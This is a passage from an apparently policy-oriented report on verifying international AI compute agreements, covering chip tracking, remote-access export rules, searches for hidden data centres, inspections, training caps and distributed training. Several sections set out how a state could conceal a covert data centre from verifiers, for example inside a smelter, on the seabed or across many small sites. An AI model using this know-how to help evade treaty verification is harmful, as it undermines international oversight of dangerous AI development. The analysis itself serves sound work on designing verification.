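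A chip can also be where it should be and still do work that an export rule was meant to prevent. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government was checking similar reports, according to Fortune (2025). Location verification would not have flagged the chips, because they never left Malaysia.

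### American rules on location and remote use

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. According to Infobae, companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements but never said so in writing. Late in 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology, The Standard reported in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

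By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package. The bill would let the authorities learn where a chip is but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter proposal that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, which would be a step towards governed compute.

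A separate American rule concerns who uses the chips. Chinese companies barred from buying restricted chips had been renting them in other countries, and the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

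Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts the H100 at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) in the National Law Review, the limit applies to "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among connected sites. Chips already installed may also need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to such a company.

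Suppliers have to rely on the data centre's own customer records. If the data centre refuses to provide them, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives data centres a reason to keep records, but a shell company can hide the real customer, as it can hide a chip's real buyer. The licence requirement also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, as The Vanguard USA reports in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Somebody would have to examine the work itself to tell whether that exemption applies, because the chips' location and the customer's name don't show it.

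The Vanguard USA also reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These disclosures would give a verifier some of the data needed for a national chip balance, though the operators would be reporting it themselves.

### Chips that the balance leaves out

Older chips are hard to count because nobody tracked them when they were new. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers it covers. Older stock matters less each year as sales grow. If sales always grew 2.5-fold each year, chips more than four years old would make up less than 3 per cent of all the capacity ever sold. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Any chips they missed would remain a threat, but the hidden stock couldn't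 grow.

Counting chips this way depends on covering every factory. China makes its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series, and a verifier without access to Chinese factories would have to estimate how many they produce. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But if Nvidia produced 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 3 per cent of that would still be 300,000. An agreement that includes China would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as at TSMC. Secret factories are a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, and that one making simpler chips would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

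Consumer GPUs, the graphics cards that people buy for gaming, are the hardest chips to include in a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and there are good practical reasons for an agreement to do the same. A registry would have to track millions of cards through private homes and second-hand sales until they are discarded, and nearly all of them would never be used for anything relevant to the agreement. The cards are also poorly suited to large training runs, because they have less memory than data-centre chips and slower connections to each other. If a fast card had a third of an H100's speed, matching 50,000 H100s would take 150,000 cards, plus more to make up for time lost waiting for data.

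The objection to exempting gaming cards is that a state could buy them in bulk through ordinary shops, and they would never appear in its balance. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could make consumer hardware more useful for forbidden work. A company might also design "gaming" cards that are good at training AI to fit the exemption, much as Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US export controls.

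An agreement could exempt individual owners but require sellers to report bulk orders and operators to declare large installations of any chip. These rules would catch a careless buyer, but a state could still avoid the sales reports by spreading its purchases over many shops and front companies. Inspectors would then have to find where it had gathered the chips.

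## Searching for hidden data centres

The chip balance left about 50,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, so a search is needed. Chips in use need electricity, cooling and maintenance staff, and searchers can look for signs of all three.

### Why the search is likely to fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems. They build on a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which would halt the development of dangerous AI capabilities. They use "control regime" to mean the system of monitored data centres that should hold every relevant chip.

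- **Prevent escape from the control regime:** no monitored data centre breaks the agreement.
- **Prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition:** every new chip goes to a monitored data centre.
- **Detect hidden capacity:** the verifier finds all existing chips outside the regime and brings them in.

They then ask which of these problems becomes unsolvable first as better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a violation requires. The first two have crude fallbacks: if monitoring fails, inspectors can cut the power to a known data centre, and if tracking fails, governments can stop production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Inspectors also monitor and track each chip individually, so their work becomes more expensive but not impossible when a violation needs fewer chips. Any secret chip factories would also be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

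Detection has no such fallback, because nobody can shut down a site they haven't found. Smaller sites also produce weaker signals, and a larger number of ordinary buildings look like them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection will fail first, yet two of the eight proposals they compared include no method for finding hidden sites.

The analysis covers only technical feasibility. A state that expels the inspectors also removes the first fallback, so escape may be harder to prevent in practice than the ranking suggests, though the verifier would at least know about it.

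### What searchers look for

The most useful clue in satellite images is cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, using rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building stands out.

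Infrared images show a data centre's heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin mine, in which the satellite company SatVu could pick out warm cooling systems and transformers. SatVu said the image showed that the site was operating. But satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and even a warm AI data centre isn't suspicious in itself if an agreement allows people to keep running existing models.

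Electricity records can reveal a large load that barely changes between day and night, which may be a data centre. Smelters, chemical plants, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, however, and the US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A state can also keep a data centre out of the records by generating its own power.

Signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications, is of limited help. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but only inside the building. Traffic with the outside world is modest, and the operator can cut the connection altogether. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even from an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

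The remaining methods depend on people. Spies can recruit someone who works at the site, whistleblowers can come forward, and inspectors can interview staff. A verifier can also track where AI researchers work, and ask questions if several well-known ones leave their jobs and nobody can say where they went. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, partly because it may make electronic communications less secure.

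Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work even if a state splits its AI development among fairly small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful, because small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Both can be right, depending on how many people know about a site. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 87 per cent with 200 such people, but 18 per cent with 20. A state can reduce the chance further by choosing loyal staff and not telling technicians that the site is secret.

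*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected state from those that need its approval. Most of the methods above fall fairly clearly on one side:

| Method | Does the searcher need the state's cooperation? |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible or infrared | No |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes, for access to its airspace, unless they fly in secretly |
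| Electricity records | Yes, or at least the utility company's |
| Signals intelligence | No |
| Ground or underwater sensors | Yes, unless someone plants them secretly |
| Spies | No |
| Whistleblowers | Not strictly, but legal protection makes reports more likely |
| Interviews by inspectors | Yes |
| Tracking researchers' employment | Only for records that aren't public |

### How small a site can searchers find?

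The evidence gets worse quickly as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | Satellite images reliably reveal it | Difficult to hide, but searchers can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Searchers can't rule it out |
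| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive outside sign | A human source may be the only hope |

The largest sites are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes one that OpenAI is planning in Abilene, Texas, which will cover more land than 450 football pitches and need as much electricity as the population of Seattle. But there are probably 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide, and millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much power as the smallest site in the table.

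The 10 MW limit for satellite images comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which predicts from such images whether a building is a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This small open study is weaker evidence than its neat cut-off suggests. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses also don't prove that small sites are invisible, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. Finding every large data centre doesn't show how many other buildings the classifier would wrongly flag. If it flagged one in 1,000 ordinary buildings, a country with a million of them would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. Koopmanschap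 and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

The limit is also likely to rise when counted in H100-equivalents, because the signal depends on power and newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and about 23,000 at the second.

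Concealment probably matters more than any of this. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause in AI development seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though concealment may raise this number. A reader made a serious point in reply, since the concealed sites are the ones that matter most, by quoting the paper's statement that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000.

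### Under water, under ground or in an ordinary factory

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined in detail whether a state could train a leading model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice.

A verifier probably couldn't find underwater data centre pods once they were running. The pods would release 150 to 200 MW of heat, but at a depth of 35 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming at the surface within natural variation. Their transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, which an underwater microphone could pick up from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so the verifier would probably have to place microphones inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations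 make the same hum, so a microphone alone couldn't identify a data centre.

Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that stop doing so. Tracking ships would not reveal a cable laid before the agreement began, but large training runs need frequent repairs. The Llama 3 run described earlier had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, and regular visits by repair ships would attract attention.

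Teague and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced state could do it, but there are better places to hide a data centre. Technicians can easily reach one in a disused mine, and the state can pass off the construction work as mining. An ordinary industrial building is simpler still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there. Baker and colleagues also mention hidden rooms inside declared data centres, which inspectors would have to look for during construction.

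The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has tried to estimate how much compute a state could hide by any method. A passage quoted under *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that, under a deal between the United States and China, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal and both sides acted competently. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's older count. *Introducing Plan A* similarly reports that the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent unfound.

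These are informed guesses. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. "Without unambiguous evidence" also covers cases where the United States strongly suspects a hidden site but can't prove it exists. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* puts the median estimate of smuggling into China given earlier at roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, about twice the 1.4 per cent at the top of the group's range. The estimates don't contradict each other, because smugglers faced weaker controls than such a deal would impose and their chips went to many buyers rather than one secret project. But the smuggling estimate suggests that 1.4 per cent is not a safe upper limit unless the new controls work much better than the old ones.

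### Do the methods fail together?

All these estimates come from open research, but intelligence agencies also have spies, intercepted messages and better satellites, and they can combine what they learn. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies may be able to find smaller sites than published studies suggest. They also point out that images and electricity records are independent sources, so electricity records may reveal suspicious power use in a building that looks normal.

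Suppose satellite images have an 80 per cent chance of revealing a certain kind of hidden site, and electricity records have a 70 per cent chance. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss the site is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 94 per cent.

If the state puts the data centre inside an aluminium smelter, both methods fail, and the chance of finding the site falls from 94 per cent to zero. The smelter already has large industrial buildings and draws a huge, steady electrical load, so the extra heat and electricity use attract no attention.

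A verifier usually won't know whether the site it is looking for is disguised. If half of all hidden sites use the disguise, satellite images reveal 40 per cent of hidden sites and electricity records reveal 35 per cent. If the two methods were independent, the chance of finding a site with at least one of them would be 61 per cent. The true figure is 47 per cent, because both methods miss the same disguised sites.

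A third method helps most if the disguise doesn't affect it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an employee reports the site, whatever the building looks like:

| Share of hidden sites in disguise | Images and electricity records | With a possible report from an employee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Half | 47% | 63% |
| All | 0% | 30% |

Whistleblowing employees add very little to the search for undisguised data centres, but they offer the only chance of finding disguised ones. A verifier choosing between a better satellite and a better whistleblower programme should therefore consider which kind of site it is currently missing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) lists whistleblowing among the mechanisms that could serve many different policies.

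Some measures that conceal a data centre also create new signals. A state that generates its own electricity can keep the site's power use out of the utility's records, but generators or a new power plant may show up in satellite images. Burying the site hides it from above but requires excavation, and governments already have ways to detect underground construction. The most dangerous disguises hide several signals at once without creating a new one.

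Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much their secret methods add. Before 1991, national agencies either missed Iraq's secret nuclear work or did not tell the IAEA what they knew. An agency may also be reluctant to show a rival its evidence, because the rival could learn from it how to hide the next site.

### From a find to an inspection

If the search succeeds, the verifier knows where the data centre is and can estimate its computing capacity, though the estimate may be uncertain. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI assessment that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at one American site. Epoch based this number on satellite images of turbines that seemed to be connected and on earlier tweets by Elon Musk. A state is unlikely to make public statements about a secret data centre, and such statements can also mislead.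 The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements didn't match the activity visible at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

A data centre's use is much harder to determine from outside. Epoch AI can estimate the power and computing capacity of Google's publicly known Nebraska site, but it marks its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Finding a hidden data centre can prove that the state left it off its declaration, but the verifier has to get inside to learn what the chips did.

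This is the purpose of a challenge inspection, in which one party demands access to a site it suspects, whether or not the other party has declared it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. Inspectors could count the chips and read their serial numbers, which would show how many of the missing 50,000 they had found. They could then secure any logs and saved models and start to reconstruct how the chips were used.

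Inspectors have to arrive quickly. Satellites might detect the lorries needed to remove 10,000 H100s, which would fill about 1,250 servers if each holds eight, but they can't detect the deletion of stored models. An agreement that allows a week's notice may therefore let inspectors find the chips but lose the evidence of how the chips were used.

The state may also refuse. Teague and colleagues argue that rejecting underwater microphones or regular seabed surveys would itself raise significant suspicion. A refusal is weaker evidence, however, if innocent states often refuse too. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 states have a hidden site, and 80 of those would refuse an inspection. If 180 of the 900 innocent states would also refuse, perhaps to protect military secrets, then 80 of the 260 refusals come from states with a hidden site, so a refusal raises the probability of a hidden site from 10 to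 31 per cent. If 540 innocent states would refuse, the probability rises only to 13 per cent.

Negotiators can make a state's refusal of an inspection stronger evidence that it is hiding a data centre by leaving it fewer innocent reasons to refuse. They could let the host cover unrelated equipment and limit inspectors to checking for AI chips, their power supply and their cooling. The agreement could also make refusal itself a violation, so that the other parties could respond without the verifier first having to prove what was in the building.

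Once inspectors have access, they can monitor the chips or have them shut down. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a shutdown for chips whose use inspectors can't verify, with continuous checks that they stay off. After a shutdown, inspectors don't need to know what each computation is for, but somebody still has to watch the chips. Otherwise the state could move them to another building, and the search would have to start again.

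## How much ungoverned compute is enough to break a rule

A verifier can confirm compliance with some rules even if searchers never find the 50,000 H100-equivalents missing from the state's chip balance. If a rule forbids training runs above a certain size, and all the ungoverned chips together couldn't complete such a run, the verifier can conclude, without knowing where the chips are or what they computed, that nobody used them to break the rule.

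This argument needs three premises. The compute threshold must be correct, meaning that no run below it can produce the kind of model the rule is meant to prevent. The prover must be unable to pool the chips with others that the verifier didn't count. And the prover's time must be limited, because even a single chip will eventually exceed any threshold.

### Time to violation

The formula for the size of a computation also gives the time that a set of chips needs to break a cap:

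time to violation = threshold FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
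| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the training compute of some well-known models. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the 50,000 missing chips could do in two days. OpenAI's GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same chips could do in 38 days.

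Up to 70,000 chips could be missing, and a 5 per cent error in accounting for the 150,000 known ungoverned chips could hide the work of another 7,500. Together, these 77,500 chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year instead of 19 months. An H100 is also twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the agreement counts every operation equally, a prover that trains in 8 bits could halve all these times.

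### The caps in four proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training above a stated size. They are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Cap on a training run | Time for 50,000 H100s to reach it | H100s that would reach it in a year |
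|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 hours | about 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 days | about 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 19 months | about 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 19 months | about 80,000 |

If a secret run can last at most a year, 50,000 missing chips are too few to break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. For a cap of 10²⁵, the verifier would have to account for all but 800 of the state's million or so chips, and the chip balance isn't nearly that precise. Under the two lower caps, the verifier therefore can't rule out a violation just by estimating how many chips are missing, and still has to find them.

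Miotti and colleagues also limit the speed of a cluster to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s at peak speed), and Aguirre limits it to 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s). A cluster at the lower limit would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit largely enforces the cap. At the higher limit it would need only 9.5 months, so somebody would still have to check what it was running.

Two existing laws use similar compute thresholds to impose requirements without forbidding the training. According to Rahman, the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP.

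### A cap that has to fall as algorithms improve

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Training a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, in three years. A cap intended to prevent that model would have to fall by the same factor. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 9.5 months to train the model today, but 11 days in three years.

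Nobody knows the real rate of improvement well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. It found reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year, but calls this method "quite unreliable" because there were so few examples.

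*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a weighted average of about a factor of 2.5 a year. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of running models, which implies a factor of 3.2 a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8). Two of the others, based on the training of language models and of image-recognition systems, are 2.7 and 2.5 a year.

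| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | A 10²⁵ cap after three years | Time for 1,000 H100s to reach the new cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 36 days |
| Tadepalli, average | 2.5 times | 6.4 × 10²³ | 19 days |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 32 hours |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | 10²² | 7 hours |

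Tadepalli's fourth estimate is only 9 per cent a year, because it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that the savings from better algorithms depend heavily on scale. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 in a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for language models. These low figures offer a verifier little reassurance, because even the lowest cap in the four proposals is a hundred million times larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP, and at that size the improvements that depend on scale count too.

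The same study found that 72 per cent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, which most language models now use. Progress may therefore come in jumps, and a jump could suddenly leave a treaty's cap far too high even if the cap falls by a fixed percentage each year.

### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so chips at separate sites would spend most of their time waiting for data over the internet. The DiLoCo family of methods reduces the waiting by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. The sites can also compress what they send.

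Rahman identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about half the lowest cap in the four proposals. The chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, and compressing the data 146-fold caused negligible loss of quality. The compression method was SparseLoCo, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) also used to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. That model scored 61 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 33 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

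In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model into seven parts so that no contributor's machine held all of it. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model while machines kept joining and leaving. The system was 63 per cent as efficient as a central cluster of H100s. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which about 20 H100s in one room could have done in the same time. The run shows that people can pool consumer GPUs to train a model, but its scale was far below any of the proposed caps.

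Larger runs across many sites will probably lose more efficiency, but Rahman's simulation suggests that a well-funded developer could still exceed existing training thresholds using only sites too small for proposed registration rules to cover. The simulation extrapolates from experiments on AI models with at most 16 billion parameters, using at most 16 copies of the model, so the efficiency loss at larger scales is uncertain. Rahman recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. A run spread over many sites also needs more staff, any of whom might report it.

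Pooling chips across sites weakens a search more than it weakens a chip balance. The balance limits the total number of missing chips, so it makes little difference where they are. If all 50,000 were spread over many buildings and ran at 63 per cent of normal efficiency, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 92 days, instead of 58 days in one building. But a search that rules out any hidden site above 10,000 H100-equivalents does not limit the size of a run, because several smaller sites could work together. The prover might also add chips that the balance omits, such as gaming cards or chips missing from another country's balance.

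Distributed training also weakens proposals to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that under such a limit, a training run would spend more than 99 per cent of its time on communication. A method that cuts communication to a tenth would therefore make the run almost ten times faster.

Experts disagree about how widely compute can be spread out and still be pooled for training. Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models on large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Harack and colleagues assume that training across separate data centres will lose little efficiency, and conclude that rules must cover small data centres as well as large ones. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their verification plans would still work if it came true. A verifier should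 probably make the same assumption, because underestimating pooling could lead it to miss a violation.

### How long a secret run can last

A secret run has no fixed time limit, but a very long one may not be worth finishing. If chips and algorithms improve quickly, a developer that starts later with better equipment can overtake one that started early. Rahman uses a formula from Sevilla and colleagues (2022) for the longest run that makes sense:

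longest useful run = 1 / (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

The growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Rahman estimates these factors at 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending. The longest useful run is therefore 1 / (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) years, or about four and a half months. In that time, the 50,000 missing H100s could perform 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

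He also considers a strict treaty that slows yearly growth to 6 per cent for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for spending. A run can then usefully last 740 days, in which the same chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any cap in the four proposals allows. But slower software progress also helps, because caps can be lowered more slowly. With software improving by 50 per cent a year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall only to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years.

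The formula describes a developer that wants to stay competitive. A state that wants one particular capability, however late, may be willing to wait longer. The risk of discovery, rather than competition, may limit how long its run lasts, since inspectors and whistleblowers have more chances to expose a two-year run than a two-month one.

### Running and adapting models that already exist

A training cap is based on the assumption that the prover has to train the model itself. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take 100 H100s about 30 years, but Meta published the weights, so anyone can download them.

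By a common approximation, a model performs two FLOP per parameter for each token it generates, or about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for Llama 3.1-405B. Even at 10 per cent utilisation, the 100 H100s could generate about 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 words, a second.

Fine-tuning takes more compute than this, but far less than the original training. It requires about six FLOP per parameter for each token of data, so adapting the same model with a billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 100 H100s could do it in 17 hours. Scher and colleagues set a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP for fine-tuning, but this example would stay far below it.

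Rahman notes that developers can also partly make up for less training by using more compute at inference, each time they run the model. A model trained just below the cap might therefore match one trained above it, but it would use more compute per answer.

A verifier can't rule out forbidden inference or fine-tuning by showing that only a few thousand chips are missing. If somebody has stolen the weights of a powerful model, or its developer has released them, a cluster too small to train the model can still run and fine-tune it.

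### Keeping weights inside governed hardware

Aarne and Petrie propose addressing this by keeping the weights of powerful models on governed chips, which would block transfers to any unapproved device. They call this a "logical wall" around the governed hardware. The owner of a small ungoverned cluster could still run models, but wouldn't have access to a powerful one.

The wall would prevent people from taking finished models out, but somebody could still train a powerful model outside it unless ungoverned compute is also limited. Aarne and Petrie want to make the ungoverned stock so small that nobody could gather enough of it for dangerous development. After a census of existing chips, they hope to recall some and retrofit them with the mechanism.

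However, a single compromised device may be enough to leak a model, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The wall also cannot contain models like Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights are already public. It also does not stop outsiders from training a smaller model on a powerful model's answers, if they can obtain enough of them. The proposal therefore works best for future models whose developers have never released them and limit others' access to them.

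### A moving frontier or a fixed level of danger?

Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so permanently limiting what small clusters can do seems hopeless. Aarne and Petrie think such a limit is unnecessary because it is enough to govern the most capable models at any given time. Better algorithms usually help large training runs too, so developers with more compute should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones.

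The opposing view is that some capabilities are dangerous at a fixed level, however far ahead the best models are. Koopmanschap and Barten take this view when they argue that the threshold must keep falling to cover the same dangerous capabilities.

Suppose the largest legal run today takes 10²⁷ FLOP and a hidden cluster can manage 10²⁵. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If this continues for three years and the hidden cluster doesn't grow, the largest legal run will be 125 times bigger and the gap will grow from 100-fold to 12,500-fold. But if algorithms also improve threefold each year, the hidden cluster's 10²⁵ FLOP will by then achieve what would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. It could therefore train a much more capable model than it can now, although that model would be much further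 behind the best ones.

The world has become safer if what matters is the gap between the hidden cluster and the leading developers. But if some weapon-related capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's algorithms, the hidden cluster will reach it after about two years, whatever the leading developers do.

The dispute depends partly on how much time the defenders have. In this example, the hidden cluster needs about four years to match today's largest legal run, because better algorithms have to make up a 100-fold difference in compute. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, it needs two years, and if they improve twofold a year, it needs almost seven. The defenders have to recognise the danger and put protections in place within that time.

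That may be realistic for software security, where a stronger model could find and repair vulnerabilities before a weaker one can exploit them. It is harder for biological weapons, because a vaccine must still be produced and distributed after it is designed. The developers with the most compute must also be willing to protect everyone else, and a state may not want to rely on a rival's developers for its defence.

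Aarne and Petrie concede that even small quantities of compute might be dangerous. They don't think restrictions on new consumer chips would help much in that case, because nobody could recall the cards already sold. The world would have to rely on intelligence agencies and police, with help from AI. They also want governments to keep reviewing the thresholds and to tighten the limits on ungoverned clusters if the models that run on them are more dangerous than expected.

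Their argument is strongest for agreements that let leading developers keep advancing under supervision. If an agreement halts AI development, legal models stop improving, but secret ones may continue to improve. Scher and colleagues propose capping new training runs worldwide at 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of compute the 50,000 missing chips could deliver in 14 hours.

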